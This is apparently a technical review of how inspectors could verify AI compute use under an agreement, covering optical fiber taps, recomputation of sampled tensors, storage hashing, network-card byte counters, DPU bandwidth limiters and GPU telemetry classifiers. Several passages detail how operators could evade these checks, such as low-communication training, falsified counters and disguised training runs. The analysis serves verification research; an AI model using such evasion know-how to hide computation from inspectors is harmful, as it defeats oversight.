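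An optical splitter is a piece of glass, so an operator can't program it to leave out a flow, as it could program a switch to do when sampling traffic. If GPUs in two pods exchange gradients over a tapped fiber, part of that light reaches the inspector's recorder whatever the switches report. Inspectors still have to check that each splitter is genuine and that every cable has one. In his MIRI working paper, Cankaya suggests making splitters easy to swap, so that inspectors can remove one without warning and test it in a laboratory. The electronics behind the splitter are much harder to examine. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya calls the taps a "critical point of failure" for both sides.

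### Which links can spare the light

Engineers measure lost light in decibels. If a fraction *t* of the light stays on the link, the loss is −10 log₁₀ *t*, so a splitter that diverts 10% causes a 0.46 dB loss. Imperfections and two splices add up to 0.3 dB more.

A link has only so much light to lose. Corning's *Optical power strength loss?*, a white paper from the fiber manufacturer, gives the limits for DR4, a common type of 400-gigabit transceiver. The transmitter may be as weak as −2.9 dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt), and the receiver has to work at −5.9 dBm. A link built from the worst permitted parts can therefore lose 3 dB. By Cankaya's figures, each connector takes 0.35 dB and 100 meters of fiber take 0.04 dB. That leaves the following:

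| Light sent to the tap | Loss to the link | Spare, four connectors | Spare, two connectors | Strength of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 dB | 1.0 dB | 1.7 dB | −13 to −10 dBm |
| 10% | 0.8 dB | 0.8 dB | 1.5 dB | −10 to −7 dBm |
| 50% | 3.3 dB | None (1.7 dB short) | None (1.1 dB short) | −3 to 0 dBm |

Cankaya calls a link marginal if it has less than 1.5 dB to spare. His overall verdict on the links between pods is a little more favorable than this table, since he considers a 5 or 10% tap feasible there with either number of connectors.

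These links usually use single-mode fiber, whose narrow core gives the light only one path. Inside a pod, many operators have installed multimode fiber, which has a wider core and works with cheaper lasers but over shorter distances. A tap on a 400-gigabit multimode link can take only 5% of the light, and only if the cable runs directly between the two machines. Engineers also lack a suitable amplifier for the wavelength used on multimode links, so Cankaya doesn't expect passive taps to work on them. Replacing the multimode parts with single-mode ones would cost about 1% as much as the data center, or 0.1% if the operator orders single-mode parts from the start. The industry is already moving to single-mode fiber.

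Real transceivers do much better than the standard requires. Corning tested 13 transceivers for 400-gigabit links, each at half its rated distance, with a splitter that took half the light. All worked, with 4.3 to 9.1 dB to spare. One DR4 receiver made no errors at −11 dBm, less than a third of the light it should need under the standard.

But Corning sells these taps, and a bench test of 13 parts can't show how a cluster with many thousands of links would perform. Cankaya cites measurements from Meta's data centers, where some links receive far less light than most. He expects even 0.5 dB of extra loss to cause measurably more failures. Cisco warns that tight signal margins make fast transceivers more vulnerable to dust, heat and mechanical stress. A brief fault on one link can interrupt a whole training job, so the main drawback of a tap may be lost computing time.

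A smaller split protects the operator's link but makes the copy harder to read. In a laboratory, researchers have read signals as weak as −9.7 dBm at the speed of today's 400-gigabit links, so a 10% copy is just about bright enough. More sensitive detectors, already used in long-distance transceivers, work down to about −12 dBm. On the coming 1.6-terabit links, the signal changes twice as fast and the weakest signal read in published work is −4.8 dBm, so the copy would need an amplifier.

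### Sampling the links between pods

Cankaya works through the design for the unit of 32 servers and 256 GPUs from his border estimate. He assumes eight spine switches for traffic to other units, each with 64 ports:

8 × 64 × 400 Gb/s = 204.8 Tb/s.

At full load, a day of this traffic would fill more than two million one-terabyte drives. If inspectors recorded only the same few links in full, the operator would use the others to avoid being recorded. Cankaya instead puts splitters on every link and sends the copies to an optical selector, a switch that connects one copy at a time to a recorder. The selector chooses at random, so the operator never knows which link the inspector is recording.

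Eight switches with 64 ports each have 512 ports, but Cankaya then counts "256 400G fibers". The two figures agree if half the ports connect to the unit's own servers and half to other units. That makes 256 outgoing links, which at 400 Gb/s in each direction also carry 204.8 Tb/s. But 256 is then the number of links, not fibers. Each link needs at least one fiber per direction, so there are at least 512 fibers to tap. A DR4 link spreads its data across four fibers per direction, so a unit with DR4 transceivers has 2,048.

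One direction of one link carries 400 Gb/s, or about 0.2% of the total. Cankaya wants to capture 0.01% of the total, about 20 Gb/s, so the recorder would have to keep about a twentieth of what the selector lets through. He estimates that a selector with 256 inputs would cost $10,000 to $15,000 and an FPGA to process the data would cost $5,000. Amplification and splices bring his estimate to about $25,000, or 0.2% of the unit's $12 million price.

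That price includes only one selector. To record all four fibers of a DR4 link at once, in either direction, a unit would need eight selectors, and the total would be closer to 1% of its price. Cankaya's list of unsolved problems includes data spread over several fibers and the need for a selector that is easier to mass-produce.

Storage is another constraint. At the border, the operator keeps the original traffic and the inspector keeps hashes of it, but no operator can store all its internal traffic. Either the recorder has to keep the sampled data itself, or the operator has to reproduce it exactly on demand. Sampling at 20 Gb/s produces about 220 terabytes a day. At the hard-drive prices in the border estimate, storing a year of samples would cost more than a tenth as much as the unit, so the recorder would have to delete most samples soon after taking them or take fewer. The samples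 would also have to stay in the building because they contain pieces of the operator's models.

### How many captures an inspector needs

These links mostly carry tensors, large arrays of numbers such as gradients or parts of a KV cache. Under Cankaya's scheme, the operator labels each transfer with the job, the kind of tensor, the layer of the model and the training step or token position. To check a capture, a verification cluster loads the declared model and reruns the part of the work that should have produced the tensor. If the label is false, the rerun would produce different numbers. A gradient depends on a whole batch of training text, and a slice of KV cache can depend on tens of thousands of tokens, so a match by chance is practically impossible.

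The formula for challenges at the border applies here too. If 1% of the transfers are undeclared and the inspector checks 500 random captures, the chance of finding at least one undeclared transfer is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%.

Low-communication training can push the undeclared share far below 1%. Suppose several units each train a copy of the 671-billion-weight model and synchronize every 100 steps. If a unit sends its 1.34 terabytes over all 256 links at once, the burst lasts a tenth of a second and happens once every 1,000 seconds. A capture at a random moment has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of catching it. An inspector who took one capture per second would still have a 95% chance of catching a burst within eight hours. Sending the gradients slowly would make them easier to find, because some would nearly always be on the links.

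If the unit is only supposed to serve users and can do so without any other pod, any captured gradient is suspicious and the inspector needs few if any reruns. But if permitted training already fills half the capacity, the hidden gradients are only 0.02% of the traffic, and the inspector needs about 14,300 reruns for a 95% chance of finding them.

All this assumes that the operator labels its transfers. Without labels, the inspector would have to search for each captured tensor among the enormous number of intermediate results in a rerun.

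The computation also has to be reproducible. Cankaya has shown that reruns of inference can match to the last bit, but he did not test training. If the recorder has kept the tensor itself, a near match is enough to identify the computation that produced it. But tolerating near matches is risky on links this fast. If inspectors ignored the last bit of every 16-bit number, a sixteenth of the declared traffic could carry undeclared data.

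Finally, the operator must not be able to predict or detect which link the selector has chosen, or it could send its gradients over the other links.

Honest errors also limit what one failed check can prove. If one in 1,000 honest captures fails because of a technical fault, 500 checks have a 39% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to test the system for typical errors beforehand and agree on how they would investigate a failure.

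### What cover has to reproduce

Cover traffic on these links has to consist of tensors from real, declared work, because random bytes would not match a rerun of that work, just as they wouldn't at the border. The operator has to use accelerator time to compute a gradient that matches a declared batch of text.

Adding genuine traffic makes the undeclared transfers a smaller share of the total but doesn't hide them. An operator needs ten times as much total traffic to reduce that share from 1% to 0.1%, and the inspector can cancel the effect by checking 5,000 captures instead of 500. The operator could send the same genuine tensors repeatedly, which would use bandwidth but no accelerator time. Inspectors would have to compare the total traffic with what the declared work needs to notice this.

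A hidden run that stays inside one unit never crosses the tapped links, so its operators don't need to disguise its traffic. To see that traffic, inspectors could move the splitters down to the links between spine and leaf switches, or between leaf switches and servers. Cankaya estimates that tapping the optical levels of the compute network would cost 0.2 to 1.5% of the data center's cost, with the lower levels costing the most because they may need new transceivers.

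### Hashing the storage network

Storage traffic is light enough for inspectors to hash all of it. Cankaya's unit has 128 storage ports of 200 Gb/s, or 25.6 Tb/s, but they are idle most of the time. DeepSeek's storage system, which he uses as a guide, averages about 3 gigabytes per second and peaks at about 40. He assumes an average load of 6% of capacity and plans enough hashing capacity for twice that, about 3 Tb/s per unit. Several units would share a bank of hashing devices, so a burst from one unit could use capacity the others left free. The operator would have to avoid filling all its storage links at once.

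The appendix to Cankaya's note puts the cost at 0.6 to 0.75% of the unit's price before any retrofit. But the parts he lists add up to only 0.3 to 0.5%, the range he gives in the main text, with three to six FPGAs costing $15,000 to $30,000 and the optical receivers $20,000 to $30,000. The total reaches the appendix's range if the operator also has to replace multimode transceivers, which costs almost $40,000.

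Hashing may be easier here than at the border. Storage transfers can use packets of up to 9,000 bytes, and Amodo Design found that its test server could keep up with a 400-gigabit link at that size with every algorithm it tried. At 3 Tb/s, a unit would need about eight such servers, or a few FPGAs if they work as Cankaya expects.

The hashes commit the operator to a record of three kinds of transfer:

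- **Models loaded.** A verification cluster can compare the weights that a pod received with the list of approved models.
- **Datasets read.** A pod that only answers users has little reason to read large collections of training text.
- **Checkpoints saved.** These are copies of a model in training, kept in case the run crashes. A checkpoint of the 671-billion-weight model takes up about 5.4 terabytes, and serving gives a pod no reason to write so much.

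Inspectors can also start from checkpoints of permitted training to recompute the gradients they capture between pods. The operator has to keep the original data at least until the checks are done. Cankaya thinks the operator could keep training data and some checkpoints indefinitely.

He points out that storage taps can reveal that a pod loaded an undeclared model, but not that it did extra work with a declared one. The taps could also miss a training run that starts from random weights and saves its checkpoints to drives inside the servers. The run's training text might be too small to notice, since each pod in the Llama example took in only 278 kilobytes per step.

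### Copper, large pods and encrypted links

Splitters work only on fiber, so they can't copy the data that the 72 GPUs in one of NVIDIA's GB200 racks exchange over copper. NVIDIA plans a rack with 576 GPUs and, according to press reports that Cankaya cites, about 150 terabytes of fast memory. At 8 bytes per weight, that is enough memory to train a model with almost 19 trillion weights. Cankaya believes such a rack could train what counted as a frontier model in early 2026 without sending anything over fiber. But the training might take too long. Lucid Computing's example run of 69 million GPU-hours would take 576 current GPUs almost 14 years, or nearly three years if each new GPU were five times as fast.

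Cankaya describes two ways to tap copper. The maker of the switch chip inside the rack could add an output that copies a sample of the traffic. This would not slow the network, but only the manufacturer can do it. Engineers could instead insert a retimer, a chip that cleans up and resends the signal, and read the data from that. Today's retimers each add about 60 nanoseconds of delay, and their makers would have to add a port for the copy. He expects either method to take at least a year to reach manufacturing. Both would also use a complex chip that the two governments would have to trust, in place of the piece of glass in an optical tap.

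Google's pods of more than 9,000 chips could keep a whole frontier run off the tapped links, and the links inside a pod are also hard to tap. Google sends light in both directions through the same fiber at the same wavelength. A tap would need extra components to separate the two directions. These components lose a lot of light, and Google's optical switches already cause much of the loss that the links can tolerate. Google could change to transceivers with a separate fiber for each direction, but it would then need twice as many optical switches unless each link also became faster. Without such a change, inspectors would depend on the border and the storage network.

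A splitter can still copy the traffic on an encrypted link, but inspectors can't match encrypted data to a computation. According to Cankaya, Google, Amazon and AMD don't encrypt the links between their AI chips. NVIDIA is moving toward encrypting them, but he expects efficient encryption between servers no earlier than its Rubin generation of chips. The remedies are the same as at the border, but a device that decrypts and re-encrypts the traffic would do more harm here because training is so sensitive to delay.

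*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes another approach. All traffic from a group of machines passes through the inspector's device, which records commitments to the encrypted data. The operator must later show that permitted work on the recorded inputs predicts a randomly chosen output well. The inspector doesn't need to tap the links within the group, but the check would miss hidden work whose results never leave the group.

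### How close the parts are to use

Splitters are ordinary products. NEOX Networks' *PacketRaven Network TAP* advertises passive taps with a 90:10 split for links of up to 400 gigabits, and the cabling company Siemon says operators typically install taps between switches. Nobody has settled whether splitting works under realistic conditions at the speeds of AI networks. Cankaya says the answer will determine whether inspectors can tap the compute and storage networks soon and at a reasonable price, and that Amodo Design is working on the question.

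The company is also building a pilot system that combines network taps and recomputation on a rack of NVIDIA H200 GPUs, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. But Baker and colleagues' list of open problems still includes software that can use the data exchanged between chips to confirm that a cluster did only its declared work. According to Lucid Computing's summary of Amodo's review of the field, work on ensuring that taps are properly installed is "not on track", and nobody has begun red-teaming recomputation.

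A limited supply of optical selectors could further delay a worldwide system. The world's stock of AI chips in early 2026, equivalent to about 15 million NVIDIA H100s, would fill 58,600 of Cankaya's units, and each unit would need at least one selector. He has in mind a type of device called an optical circuit switch. Manufacturers made about 10,000 of these in 2023 and, according to one forecast, will make more than 50,000 a year by 2029. Cankaya's total of 390,600 selectors corresponds to the 100 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI expects by 2027. He therefore suggests starting at the border, adding storage taps over some months or a year, and tapping the compute network over several years as production grows.

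## Byte counters on the network card: the MIRI experiment and the Amodo prototype

Inspectors can also count bytes inside the servers, with no splitters or special switches. Every network card keeps running totals of the bytes it sends and receives, and ordinary software can read them. In a MIRI project from July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested whether these totals would reveal training on two servers. The totals revealed it in every case tried, including one low-communication run. But the software that read the counters ran on the servers, where an operator could alter it. Amodo's prototype, from the same year, puts the control on a separate processor on the network card.

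### Two servers and one link

Each server had two 80-gigabyte NVIDIA A100 GPUs. A single 100-gigabit Ethernet link connected the servers, carrying up to 12.5 gigabytes per second in each direction. Inside each server, the GPUs exchanged data at about 32 gigabytes per second, roughly a twentieth of the rate between A100s in a typical training cluster.

A small program on each server exported the counters to a database every 15 seconds. It reported the bytes and packets that passed between the servers, the bytes that moved inside each server, and a running total of bytes sent to the other server. The researchers usually averaged about 20 readings, or five minutes of traffic, to smooth the results.

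| Workload | Model and task | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on web text for 400 steps | 2 to 3 GB/s |
| Training, mixture of experts | A Mixtral model with 3.7 billion weights, fine-tuned in a similar way | 2 to 3 GB/s |
| Serving text | Llama 2 70B, answers of up to 1,024 tokens | About 10 kB/s |
| Serving images | Stable Diffusion XL, pictures of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels | Peaks near 700 kB/s |
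| Serving video | Wan2.2, five-second clips of 480 × 832 pixels | Less than images, with long gaps |
| Low-communication training | Llama 3.1 8B, synchronizing every 500 steps | Bursts of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s |

Images produced the most serving traffic. The servers handled one image request every two seconds, so a peak of 700 kB/s is about 1.4 MB per image. Video clips are larger, but each took so much computation that the link was idle for long stretches.

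The training method put particularly heavy traffic on the link because it split the model's weights among all four GPUs. The GPUs had to collect weights from one another on every pass through the model and also exchange gradients. An operator that kept a full copy of the model on each server would only need to send the gradients.

One graph in the report shows training near 1 GB/s instead of 2 or 3. The report doesn't explain the difference. The graph's caption describes a five-minute average of gradient traffic, and averaging over a longer period could lower the figure if it included pauses. The two graphs may also count directions differently. Dell's *network efficiency* describes a similar job, fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model over 100-gigabit links, in which the cards averaged about 1.15 GB/s in each direction, or 2.3 GB/s combined. Whichever figure is right, training sent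 at least 100,000 times as much data as serving text.

Dell's cards also reached peaks five times their average. Sarbakysh and Moskvin explain that their training traffic came in spikes close to the link's full speed, but looks like a flat line at 2 GB/s because the spikes were too short for their monitor to show.

### The low-communication test

To imitate an operator trying to avoid detection, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with DiLoCo, synchronizing the two servers every 500 steps. Total traffic was about 100 gigabytes, compared with over 10 terabytes in an ordinary run, and training still progressed. The link carried nothing for most of the run, but the synchronization bursts reached 150 to 200 times the alarm threshold of 1 MB/s and set off the alarm.

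The height of these bursts depends partly on how the traffic is averaged. At two bytes per weight, one update of the model is 16 gigabytes, which the link could carry in 1.3 seconds. Averaged over five minutes, that is 0.05 GB/s. The average would be about 0.2 GB/s if the servers sent four bytes per weight and the graph counted both directions.

Synchronizing 500 times less often should cut traffic by more than the hundredfold Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured. The two runs may have differed in length or number format, but a more careful operator could probably send less data than they did, and they call their own attempt naive.

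### A rate and an hourly total

The monitor had two alarms, one for traffic above 1 MB/s and one for more than 2 gigabytes in an hour. The researchers chose these thresholds mostly by looking at their graphs. The rate threshold is a little above the image peaks and far below the DiLoCo bursts. The hourly threshold equals an average of 0.56 MB/s, so it is stricter for steady traffic. Serving text at 10 kB/s would use 36 megabytes of the hourly limit. Training at 2 GB/s would reach the limit in one second, and a single 16-gigabyte DiLoCo update would be eight times the limit.

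The rate alarm checks the speed only at the end of each 15-second interval, so it misses a burst that starts and stops between two checks. In 14 seconds, the link could carry 175 gigabytes, or nearly eleven full updates. The running total includes every byte that passes, so it would still include that burst when the inspector next looked. An hourly total also causes fewer false alarms, because momentary speeds fluctuate during normal work.

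It can still give false alarms. An image server that kept up its peak of 700 kB/s for an hour would send 2.5 gigabytes. Loading a model would also exceed both thresholds.

A hard limit, which physically holds traffic to 1 MB/s, doesn't depend on when anyone reads a counter. Under this limit, the ordinary run's 10 terabytes, which took about 83 minutes at 2 GB/s, would take 116 days, but the DiLoCo run's 100 gigabytes would take only about 28 hours. The limit would also flatten the bursts that revealed the DiLoCo run, so only the hourly alarm would catch it. To avoid that alarm too, the operator would have to spread the traffic over 50 hours, about 36 times as long as the ordinary run took. That is well short of the 100-fold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart aimed for, though the comparison is rough because the two runs may not have done the same amount of training.

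Compression would weaken both thresholds further. The 117-fold method that Scher and Thiergart cite worked for fine-tuning, the same kind of training as in this experiment. If it could be combined with DiLoCo here, the whole run would send less than a gigabyte, which would fit within a single hour's allowance.

### From four GPUs to a data center

The comparison is less convincing for serving than for training. The text server received one request every two seconds, so each request accounted for about 20 kilobytes of traffic. At 50 requests per second, the same server would reach the 1 MB/s threshold. The researchers estimate that a production node of 72 GPUs needs about 1.4 MB/s even if it sends tokens in a compact code. They say their thresholds are specific to the models and cluster they used.

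The experiment also avoided the heaviest kinds of serving traffic. At two bytes per weight, Llama 2 70B takes up 140 of one server's 160 gigabytes of GPU memory, so the model ran on one server and didn't have to send intermediate results to the other. In production, operators often spread a model over many servers, where KV cache transfers and expert parallelism can produce gigabytes of traffic per second. Traffic at such a site would constantly exceed a threshold of 1 MB/s per server. Inspectors would have to count the traffic entering and leaving each group of servers that holds one copy of the model.

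Training, by contrast, would probably be easier to see with larger models, because they have more gradients to exchange. Faster GPUs and faster links inside the servers would also increase the traffic by shortening each step. The researchers did not test research experiments, which take up a significant share of AI computing and may not resemble production training or serving. They also did not test non-AI work, such as weather simulation, that can run on the same chips.

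### Software on the operator's own machine

In the procedure Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose, the inspector writes the monitoring program and the operator installs it. The operator then vouches that the program covers every link between servers and that nobody has changed the numbers. In the weakest version, the inspector takes the operator's word. In a stronger version, a security chip or a trusted execution environment provides cryptographic evidence.

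Without that evidence, anyone with administrator access to the server can make the program report anything. They could subtract the training traffic from the total or replay readings from a day with no hidden training. The researchers say an average developer could do this with little work. The hidden run would continue at full speed, so its slowdown factor would be 1.

As with switches, a security chip's signature would make the software harder to alter but would not reveal links the software does not cover. The prototype monitored only the main Ethernet card and the connections inside the server, so a second network card or the management network could have carried gradients without changing its readings.

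Readings from a server need some interpretation even when no one has tampered with them. During training, the graphs show about 2 GB/s and 100,000 packets per second, or 20 kilobytes per packet. That is more than twice the size of the largest packets that data centers normally use. The operating system probably counted large blocks of data before the network card divided them into packets. An inspector comparing the server's figures with a switch's would therefore get a closer match from byte counts than from packet counts.

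Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that engineers could install the software in a couple of person-weeks, with no new hardware. It doesn't need to read messages. They see it as a way for companies within one country to build confidence, and say that it isn't ready for production use. A company could use it to support a voluntary promise, but a rival government would have little reason to believe the numbers.

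### Amodo's limiter

Amodo's prototype limits bandwidth with a data processing unit, or DPU, a network card that has its own processor and memory. NVIDIA's BlueField-3, which Amodo used in its hashing tests, has 16 processor cores, 32 gigabytes of memory and a 400-gigabit connection. It runs Linux separately from the server's operating system.

A small switch built into the card handles the server's traffic. NVIDIA's *vSwitch and Representors Model* explains that each network connection the server uses has a counterpart on the DPU. Software on the DPU uses these counterparts to set rules for the switch. A limiter could therefore delay the server's traffic with nothing installed on the server.

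Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe Amodo's prototype in one sentence as "tray-level bandwidth limiting using DPUs", and say its success supports the case for bandwidth limits. (A tray is a removable unit in a rack that holds a server and its GPUs.) They don't report what cap it enforced, how accurately it did so, or whether anyone tried to break it. Without those details, the prototype is evidence that engineers can build such a limiter, but not that it would withstand an operator determined to get around it.

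Amodo has published measurements of the same kind of card doing a harder job, hashing all the traffic on a 400 Gb/s link. The card's 16 cores were too slow with every algorithm. Its encryption hardware levelled off at about 162 Gb/s, whatever the packet size, because each packet had to travel from the card's memory to the encryption hardware and back, and the memory could not keep up. Amodo concluded that the card was not viable for hashing at full speed.

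That result is not a serious problem for a limiter, which needs only the length of each packet, not its contents. A cap would also make hashing much easier. Lucid Computing's cap of 1 Gb/s per rack is less than 1% of what the encryption hardware could hash, so one card might limit the traffic and hash everything it let through. Inspectors could then combine the cap with recomputation. Model loading would have to slow to about 160 Gb/s for the hashing to keep up, but Llama 3.1 405B would still load in about 40 seconds. Amodo's benchmark did not test this combination, and its hardware method uses a secret key, which raises the same problem as at the border gateway.

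Operators may have their own reasons to collect measurements on a DPU. *A Study of Skews, Imbalances, and Pathological Conditions in LLM Inference Deployment* (Khan and Moye, 2025) looks at how DPUs could detect uneven loads among GPUs serving a language model, since an overloaded GPU can delay everyone's answers. Newer cards also have more capacity for such work. NVIDIA's BlueField-4 has 64 processor cores and a bandwidth of 800 Gb/s.

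### Who controls the card

Moving the counter off the server puts it out of the server administrator's control, which helps when the person to guard against is a customer renting the server. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and Argus DPU Services* (2026) describes a "Zero-Trust mode" for sites with such customers, in which networking and security services run on BlueField-3 cards, isolated from the server's own software. But under an agreement on AI training, the inspector has to guard against the operator, which normally controls both the servers and the cards.

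| Where the counter runs | Who could falsify it alone | What stays outside its view |
|---|---|---|
| Program on the server | The operator or anyone with administrator access | Links the program does not read |
| DPU under the operator's control | The operator | Links that do not pass through the card |
| DPU under the inspector's control | The inspector, or the manufacturer through a hidden flaw | Links that do not pass through the card |
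| Two devices on the cable, one from each side | Neither side | Links that bypass the cable |

To trust a DPU, inspectors would need control of its passwords, software updates and settings, including the mode in which it runs. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the DPU controls its built-in switch only in one ownership mode, and Amodo ran a BlueField-3 as an ordinary network card for part of its hashing tests. If an operator could change the mode, the limiter might stop working while the same card stayed in the server. Inspectors would also have to prevent the operator from swapping the card for another.

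The operator has good reason to refuse an inspector's card. RDMA gives a network card direct access to a server's memory, including GPU memory, so a malicious card could copy model weights that the server would not otherwise send. An optical tap can only copy what is already on the fiber, and a traffic shaper outside the server handles data that the operator can encrypt first. If the two sides distrust each other, an external device is therefore easier for the operator to accept, even though it requires buying separate equipment.

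With external devices, each side can install its own. Lucid Computing suggests this for its pod uplinks but acknowledges a hardware supply-chain risk, since either side might worry about what a manufacturer had built into the equipment. Cankaya says that comparing several computers that rerun sampled work adds security only if they don't share the same weaknesses, so they need independently sourced parts and should share little code. By the same reasoning, two BlueField cards with different owners would protect less well than devices from two unrelated manufacturers.

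Even a network card that reports its traffic accurately would miss what NVLink carries between the GPUs in a rack. A GB200 rack has 18 trays, and even with a limiter on each one, the rack's GPUs could still train a model together over NVLink. If each tray could send 1 MB/s, the rack could send 18 MB/s in total, so an agreement would have to divide a rack's allowance among its trays or measure their combined traffic.

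### Checking what a server remembers

A trusted device close to the server could also check whether the server is storing a model in training. Cankaya describes a "memory challenge", in which the inspector fills a machine's memory with random data and then asks for randomly chosen parts of it. If the machine still holds other data, it won't have room for all the random data, and some answers will be wrong or late.

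Distance matters because a server could fetch the missing data from another machine. A server reads its own memory in about 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while a round trip to another server takes 1,000 to 2,000. The network card adds timing noise of tens to low hundreds of nanoseconds, so a well-placed instrument should be able to tell the two apart. Cankaya says he knows of no one who has yet demonstrated this over a network.

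Such a check would work well with a traffic limit. If a server were training a model with DiLoCo, erasing its memory would destroy its copy of the model, and the operator would have to send another copy in past the counter. At 8 bytes per weight, the training state of an 8-billion-weight model is 64 gigabytes, which would take 32 hours to reload under a limit of 2 gigabytes per hour. The operator could avoid the reload by hiding a copy on a drive inside the server, so the check would have to cover drives as well.

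The check would also interrupt honest work. Cankaya estimates that filling a whole pod's working memory would take tens of minutes, and filling the drives inside its servers would take hours. He treats memory challenges as an optional addition to network taps. Inspectors might need only a small change to taps already in place, or an expensive system with an instrument at every server, depending on how precisely they want to locate the data. He expects one instrument per group of GPUs joined by fast links to cost far less than the hardware it monitors.

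## Monitors on the accelerator itself

Network instruments miss training whose traffic stays inside one server or rack. Counters on the GPU measure that traffic and how hard the chip is working, which no network instrument can record. In 2026, two researchers showed that these readings can usually distinguish training from other work, even when someone tries to disguise it. But the readings normally reach an inspector through the operator's software, so the inspector can't rely on them unless trusted hardware protects them.

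### What a GPU can report

A GPU exchanges data over two main kinds of connection. PCIe, the standard connection inside a server, links the GPU to the CPU and usually to the network card, so a count of PCIe bytes includes most of the traffic to other servers. NVLink connects the GPU directly to neighboring GPUs. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists an H100's bandwidth as 900 gigabytes per second for NVLink and 128 for PCIe. NVIDIA's monitoring tools can report throughput on both.

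An NVLink count would include the exchanges inside a rack, but a high count would not prove that the rack was training a model. If all the experts of a model like DeepSeek-V3 are in one rack, serving the model sends about 10 megabytes per token over these links. Training it produces that traffic too, plus more during the backward pass, when the GPUs compute gradients. To interpret the total, an inspector would need to know how many tokens the rack had served.

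The GPU also has its own counters, which show how much of the time it is computing, how much memory it is using, how often it reads or writes that memory, how fast its clocks run, how hot it is and how much power it draws.

### 1,404 runs on nine GPU models

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether these readings reveal training. They used NVML, the NVIDIA software library that reads a GPU's counters, to record nine values once a second: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory used, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. They did not record NVLink traffic. Reading these counters doesn't measurably slow the GPU. A more detailed profiling tool that another research team used for a similar purpose increased running time by 1,200 to 5,300%.

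The data came from 867 training runs, 352 inference runs (running a finished model) and 185 runs of other work, such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. The runs used nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to NVIDIA's B200, with up to eight GPUs in one server. They lasted less than three minutes on average.

The researchers divided the readings into short windows, usually 30 seconds long, and calculated 166 statistics for each one. They then trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer. In the version they recommend, one forest detects whether the chip is doing AI work and a second classifies that work as training or inference. The second forest doesn't use absolute levels of power, memory or clock speed, so an operator can't disguise training as inference just by keeping those levels where they would be during inference.

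The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It missed 1.1% of the training windows and raised false alarms on 3.1% of the others. At that rate, it would raise about 6,000 false alarms every half minute at an honest site with 200,000 GPUs, so inspectors would have to look for chips that it flagged repeatedly. When the data included no disguised training, the classifier made almost no mistakes, even on GPU models it had not seen. The false alarms therefore probably occur because the classifier learned to detect disguised training, which some honest work resembles.

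The main work an agreement would permit is running servers that answer many users at once. Rahman and Tajdari did not test such servers, so the false-alarm rate on them is unknown.

### Training in disguise

The researchers disguised 421 of the training runs. They developed 20 families of disguise over five rounds and retrained the classifier after each round. To simulate a disguise that inspectors had never seen, they left one family out of the training data and tested the classifier on it. The table gives the detection rates.

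| Class of disguise | Classifier trained without disguises | Classifier trained on other disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Changing how busy the GPU appears | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| Using less memory, or imitating non-AI work | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| Presenting training as inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| Combining methods on one GPU | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Spreading training over several GPUs | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
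| Exploiting knowledge of the classifier | Not tested | 43–87% |

The average detection rate was 95.2% for the 18 families that did not depend on knowing how the classifier worked, and 92.2% for all 20. Once the training data contained examples of a disguise, the classifier caught it every time.

The detection rate was lowest, at 43%, when an evader who had studied an earlier classifier mixed LoRA training with a lot of inference. LoRA's small updates leave only a faint trace. For full fine-tuning by the same kind of evader, the detection rate was 87%.

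The multi-GPU results matter most for an agreement on large training runs, but they come from single servers and models of up to 70 billion weights, while frontier training uses thousands of servers. Rahman and Tajdari expect training at that scale to remain distinctive because the GPUs have to communicate so much. They used only a standard software framework for their disguises, and an operator that wrote its own low-level GPU programs could control the chip's activity more finely.

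### Which readings mattered

No single reading was enough to distinguish training from other work. In 35% of the 286 non-training configurations measured, the amount of computation per byte moved in memory fell within the range typical of training. The classifier therefore relies on how the readings change over time and in relation to one another. The most useful features against the hardest disguises on a single GPU were total energy use, the correlation between power and memory use, and the way memory use levels off at the start of a run.

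The paper doesn't report how much the PCIe counters contributed. By its description, at least 27 of the 166 statistics came from them, 13 for each direction plus a combined total. The researchers looked for repeating patterns in utilization, power and memory but not in PCIe traffic, although a regular rhythm is one of the clearest signs of training in network traffic. The counters also had little to record in this experiment, because GPUs in the larger servers exchanged data over NVLink and no run used a second server.

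Rahman and Tajdari attribute part of their multi-GPU result to patterns in NVLink traffic. None of the nine counters measures that traffic, so the classifier can only have detected its side effects, such as a regular dip in power while GPUs wait for one another. The study is therefore good evidence for measuring a chip's work, but it provides little evidence for or against counting the chip's network traffic.

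### Why network padding does little here

An operator who pads network traffic changes the PCIe counters but still has to do the computation that training requires. Serving needs only the forward pass, in which text goes through the model. Training also needs the backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading it in a prompt. This is also true of low-communication training, because copies of a model that synchronize every 500 steps still run a backward pass at every step.

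Inspectors can't turn this ratio into a simple energy limit, because writing answers uses a chip less efficiently than reading prompts. In Lucid Computing's example, a rack reads 450,000 tokens per second but writes only 100,000. Training takes three times as much computation per token as reading, so the rack could train the same model on about 150,000 tokens per second. Writing a token therefore takes more time than training on one. To judge whether a chip has used too much energy, inspectors would need to know how many tokens it had read and written. The hashing gateway at the border could confirm those numbers.

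Cover traffic at the accelerator has to include real computation, which takes up the chip's time. In one class of disguise, Rahman and Tajdari mixed each batch of training with 2 to 20 batches of inference. If the batches are the same size and a training batch takes three times as long as an inference batch, training slows by a factor of 1.7 to 7.7. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured four disguises directly on an H200 GPU. They cut training speed by 28 to 69%, a slowdown factor of 1.4 to 3.3.

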